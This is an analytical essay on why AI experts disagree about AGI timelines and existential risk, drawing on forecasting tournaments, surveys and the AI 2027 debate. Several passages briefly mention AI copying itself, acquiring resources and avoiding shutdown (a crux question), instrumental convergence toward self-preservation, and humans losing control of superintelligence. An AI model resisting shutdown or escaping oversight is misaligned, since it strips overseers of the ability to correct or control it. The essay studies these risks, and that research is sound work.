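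*AI 2027* is one of the most accurate forecasts Todd considered. He cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace of the original forecast curve, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected one. The group behind the scenario did this grading itself, but it published both figures.

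### Does a good record carry over to AGI?

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so this is weak evidence about AGI, but it doesn't support trusting people's long-term forecasts because their short-term ones were accurate.

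Skill at forecasting AI may also fail to carry over to related subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The scenario correctly described chatbots that turn into agents and write notes to themselves. Nardo finds that its technical forecasts held up but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Extending a trend line worked for AI capabilities, but there is no such line for what governments will do. If progress from here depends more on laws, wars and investors, past accuracy will be a poorer guide.

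The size of the experts' past errors is a poor guide to how far their AGI date should be corrected. In 2025 they expected a FrontierMath score to take more than five years, and it took little more than one, so they overestimated the wait by a factor of at least four. Dividing the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 by four would bring AGI forward to 2032, but using their forecast for AI's use at work instead would have given a much smaller correction. The panel also gave its AGI date in spring 2026, when it already knew about some of the faster progress, and a factor taken from a mathematics test does not obviously apply to a milestone that covers every office job.

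The misses do count against some views. Anyone who thought AGI was far away because they expected language models to stall by 2026 has lost their main reason. But Sutskever expected models to keep improving on tests while generalizing badly. Both he and the AI Futures Project could have predicted the high scores of 2026, so those scores can't show which of them is right.

A more direct test is due in 2030. The tournament's participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

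## Why the same evidence leaves experts apart

Standoffs like the one between Sutskever and the AI Futures Project may arise because people judge new results by what they already believe. They may also compare AI with different things, trust different measurements, use words differently, want different outcomes, or have careers that depend on a particular answer.

### Different starting beliefs

Under Bayes' rule, a person who meets new evidence should multiply the odds they gave a claim by the strength of that evidence:

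$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

Suppose Maya and Tom are judging the claim that current methods will produce AI able to do any office job by 2035. Maya starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour, or 80%. Tom starts with odds of 1 to 20, a little under 5%. An AI model then proves a famous theorem, and they agree that this was five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Maya's odds rise to 20 to 1, or 95%, and Tom's rise to 5 to 20, or 20%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they are still 75 percentage points apart.

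The gap would close if equally strong and independent results kept coming, as the third column of the table shows.

| Results so far | Maya | Tom, if he agrees about the evidence | Tom, if he thinks it equally likely either way |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 56% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 86% | 5% |

Different starting beliefs therefore can't keep people apart indefinitely unless those people also disagree about what the evidence means. In the last column, Tom thinks theorems suit current training so well that AI would have proved this one whether or not it could ever do office work. His evidence ratio is 1, so multiplying his odds by it doesn't change them, however many theorems AI proves. He isn't necessarily stubborn, since he might change his mind quickly if an AI system learned an unfamiliar job in a month. But with each new theorem Maya moves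 closer to certainty while Tom stays at 5%, so their disagreement grows as this evidence accumulates.

Maya could be making a mistake too. If all three proofs came from a single improvement in training, the second and third should change her view much less than the first.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with identical beliefs and their current beliefs and rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that identical starting beliefs are a doubtful assumption in practice. AI experts publish their estimates, so they know roughly what the others believe. If they still disagree, they probably started from different beliefs or don't trust each other's reasoning.

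### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people argue about the chance that by 2100 AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

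The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

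Participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online. Every two weeks they had a call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to respond to the danger. Scholars in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave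 answers too complicated to classify.

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. It may matter more among experts who have never had such a debate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who worked in AI or had studied it at graduate level. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Those who knew more about it were less likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks.

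But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worrying about AI may also lead people to read more about its dangers, which would explain some of the link. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, their views hardly changed, whether the passage was an alarming scenario or an ordinary news story.

### The search for cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

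Even this question would settle little between two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so they would disagree more. If METR did not find them by 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each outcome was, these changes would narrow the gap by an average of about one percentage point, or 5%.

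So learning the answer would be expected to bring the groups closer mainly because the concerned group would worry less if there were no positive finding. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

These figures are rough because people struggle to predict how they would change their minds. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants treated this as one of the most alarming things that could happen. After about an hour, the median participant said it would make a final catastrophe *less* likely, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

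Participants cared whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not peer pressure, because if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. In terms of Aumann's result, each group doubted that the other was reasoning well.

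### From risk to capability

The two groups disagreed much less about AI's eventual abilities than about existential risk. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

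The study therefore can't show why Dettmers expects a plateau and Lifland doesn't. It also can't show how far apart experts usually are, because the institute picked people with opposite views. It does show that capable people can spend weeks studying each other's arguments and understand them without changing their views much.

METR (2025) found something similar in a study more directly about AI capability. It asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought it more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more doubtful. Everyone was given the same hypothetical evidence about what AI could do, so they disagreed about the consequences of that capability.

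### What to compare AI with

Both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out this century, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside machines much cleverer than they are. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as one of several "fundamental worldview disagreements" that go beyond AI.

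One participant noticed that the groups calculated risk in opposite ways. A sceptic lists what has to go wrong. If catastrophe requires four things and each has a 30% chance, the risk is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. A concerned person lists what has to go right. If survival requires three things and each has a 70% chance, the chance of survival is $0.7^3$, or 34%, and the risk is 66%. Both calculations are about the same event, so at least one list must be wrong. One common mistake is to treat steps as independent when the same failure could cause several of them.

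The two groups also drew on different history. The sceptics pointed to technologies that spread more slowly than people expected, and to scares such as the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Suppose the comparison with human evolution implies a 50% chance of catastrophe and the comparison with earlier technologies implies practically none. Someone who gives the first comparison a weight of $w$ should then put the risk at $0.5w$. The concerned group's 20% corresponds to a weight of 40%, and the sceptics' 0.12% to about one in 400. A sceptic who gave the evolutionary comparison a weight of even 5% would have to put the risk at 2.5%, about 20 times the sceptics' median. To reach an estimate as low as theirs, a person has to be almost sure that the evolutionary comparison is wrong, or think that it implies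 a much smaller danger this century.

Forecasts of AI's effects also depend on what people compare AI to. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, while people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI that does research has no good precedent. In Field's survey, the answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool they could control and switch off, while those in the other thought of future AI more as a species with its own drives.

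It is less clear why people choose one comparison over another. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests in its summary of the 2023 study that personality may play a part, because the sceptics put in more time and met more deadlines. That is weak evidence, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters, whom the institute had picked partly for the quality of their written reasoning. Professional training could also matter. Superforecasters learn to start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly for events without precedent.

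### Tests and daily use

Experts treat a high benchmark score as strong evidence that a model can do a real job only if they think a model that couldn't do the job would have scored lower. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would. They say AI could fix the bugs in SWE-bench better than any person and still not be ready to replace software engineers. *AI 2027* also describes a gap between tests and real work, but a smaller one, and it treats tests of AI research and long software tasks as important evidence.

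Evidence in 2026 supported both views. In July, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reported on a study in which agents failed at open-ended research. METR later found that AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Both findings can be true if people choose the research questions and AI does much of the remaining work. But someone who already distrusts benchmarks will find the first more convincing, and someone who expects AI to automate research, the second.

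People's own experience with AI isn't neutral either. Two people can form opposite opinions of the same model because one gives it work that suits it and the other doesn't. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where a successful machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down.

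Still, heavy use doesn't turn every sceptic into a believer. Dettmers uses agents for most of his writing and still expects a plateau.

### Different definitions

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests said about AI's risks on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and to sort those premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, compared with 9% of their facts. A listener can easily miss that two guests mean different things by "intelligence" or "control".

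The researchers also paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk but only 37% of those about jobs. Most pairs of speakers who seemed to disagree about jobs had made claims that could both be true, perhaps because one was talking about the next few years and the other about the long run.

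Experts can agree on definitions and still disagree widely about risk, which suggests that definitions aren't the main problem. The Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe down to the size of the surviving population, and its two groups still put the probability at 0.12% and 20%. Vague words probably cause more confusion among people who only hear each other on podcasts than among people who have agreed on what they mean.

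### Different goals

*Why the Smartest People in AI Disagree*, a 2025 blog post, proposes that experts disagree about "what counts as success" rather than about technology, and so are trying to bring about different things. Some want to be first, and others want the most capable system. The post would count AI as a success only if its benefits were widely shared, it made work more rewarding and it stayed within ecological limits.

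Goals help explain what people work on. Sutskever wants to build superintelligence safely, so he has more reason than Dettmers to look for a new way of learning. But whether training runs will stop growing by December 2027 is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Two people with the same goals could still disagree about it.

The podcast study also counts against the proposal. Koçak and colleagues found that people arguing over existential risk and jobs disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values mattered much more in arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion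 app Replika, presented evidence that such companions make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the evidence, but he doubted that easing loneliness with an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered.

Values may matter more than the study suggests. Speakers left more than 40% of their values unstated, so the language models had to guess them, and people don't always say in public why they believe something. Field found that people who wanted AGI soon were much more likely to think they could always switch off a badly behaved AI. The survey doesn't show whether wanting AGI soon made them complacent or confidence in the off switch made them want it soon.

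*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also separates forecasts from goals. It sorts experts by what they expect AI to do to the world. Under the "dominance" doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. Under the "extinction" doctrine, people will lose control of it and probably die out. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI will take over much of people's work without overturning the political and economic order.

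Believers in dominance and extinction mostly agree that superintelligence is possible and may come soon. They disagree about whether its makers could control it, so one group wants to win the race to build it and the other wants to stop the race. The replacement doctrine covers views with much less in common. It includes LeCun's views as well as those in some essays by Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who both expect dramatic progress within years. The classification is useful for understanding governments' choices, but it groups people by their conclusions, so it can't explain how they reached them. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one doctrine. They also have a position of their own, since Amadori works at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

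### Money and careers

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain from being right. AI companies need investors to believe that progress will continue. LeCun's investors are betting that language models aren't enough, and Sutskever's are betting that research matters more than scale. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor said they were turning their framework into a book. Because people on every side have such interests, we can't use them to tell which view is correct.

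Evidence that interests actually change forecasts is thin. If they did so in a simple way, people in industry should be the most confident that current methods will produce AGI. When Field asked respondents to rate that claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 2.29, slightly below academics at 2.40, and safety researchers averaged 3.57. Safety researchers were also far less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. This could be because their careers depend on those risks, but people who fear AI are also more likely to choose such a career. Only about one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, and most of those came through a single fellowship, so the averages are shaky. In LEAP's much larger panel, profession explained very little.

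LeCun was already arguing that language models were a dead end when he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. His current financial interest therefore can't have caused that view, though it may make the view harder to give up. A better test than comparing professions would be to follow the same people as they change jobs and see whether their forecasts change.

### Access to unreleased models

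People inside the leading companies have one advantage, because they use new models before anyone else. Toner and colleagues say that outsiders who want to know how far AI has automated AI research depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unequal evidence. For example, METR saw material at Anthropic that it could not publish, so a reader who doubts METR's conclusion has seen less evidence than a METR researcher who accepts it.

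But access can also mislead people. Company researchers know which tasks suit their models, and AI research is among the work they build and test those models for most carefully. Someone who watches AI speed up that work every day could easily overestimate how useful it is in a hospital.

Access to internal models doesn't produce agreement either. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) found substantial disagreement among researchers about when AI would automate their own work. Sutskever helped run OpenAI for years and came to think that something important was missing. Unequal access probably explains part of the disagreement over the past few months, when internal models have improved quickly, but it can't explain arguments that began long before those models existed.

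### What happened when the two sides compared forecasts

In November 2025, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen) published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought the five together and wrote the first draft. The statement is a good test of the explanations above because the five defined their terms, knew each other's arguments and had ample opportunity to find out where they differed.

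They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, while being faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. They thought models might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but wouldn't be surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed on several policies, including outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and not putting AI in control of critical systems.

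They disagreed about what comes after. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI had fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought no company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit its pace. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. On safety, the *AI 2027* forecasters thought developers must give AI the right goals, because other ways of controlling it would fail as it became superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other controls.

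The statement doesn't name any observation that would show which side is right. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen had spent two days at the CSET workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The group said it was still working on measurements that could tell the two futures apart.

Toner and colleagues argue that such measurements are hard to find partly because both sides have assumptions that let them explain away awkward results. If a model can't use a mouse and keyboard properly, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame the software around the model and expect a quick fix. If AI automates more and more research tasks, people who expect fast progress think each one will speed up the rest, while people who expect slow progress say that these were the easy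 tasks and the hard ones remain. Like Tom, each side can think that the other's best evidence was equally likely whichever side is right.

A year later, some of the shared predictions already look too cautious. Models reached 100% on ARC-AGI 3 in November 2026. The five also predicted that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI's model produced, even though people chose the problems. Both sides made that prediction, so the mistake doesn't support either side.

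However, the AI Futures Project and Narayanan have reacted to the year differently, and they now disagree about the near term, where nobody could find a disagreement in 2025. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast for the automation of white-collar work is hard to reconcile with strong AGI probably arriving in 2029 or later, while Narayanan still expects no sudden loss of everyone's jobs.
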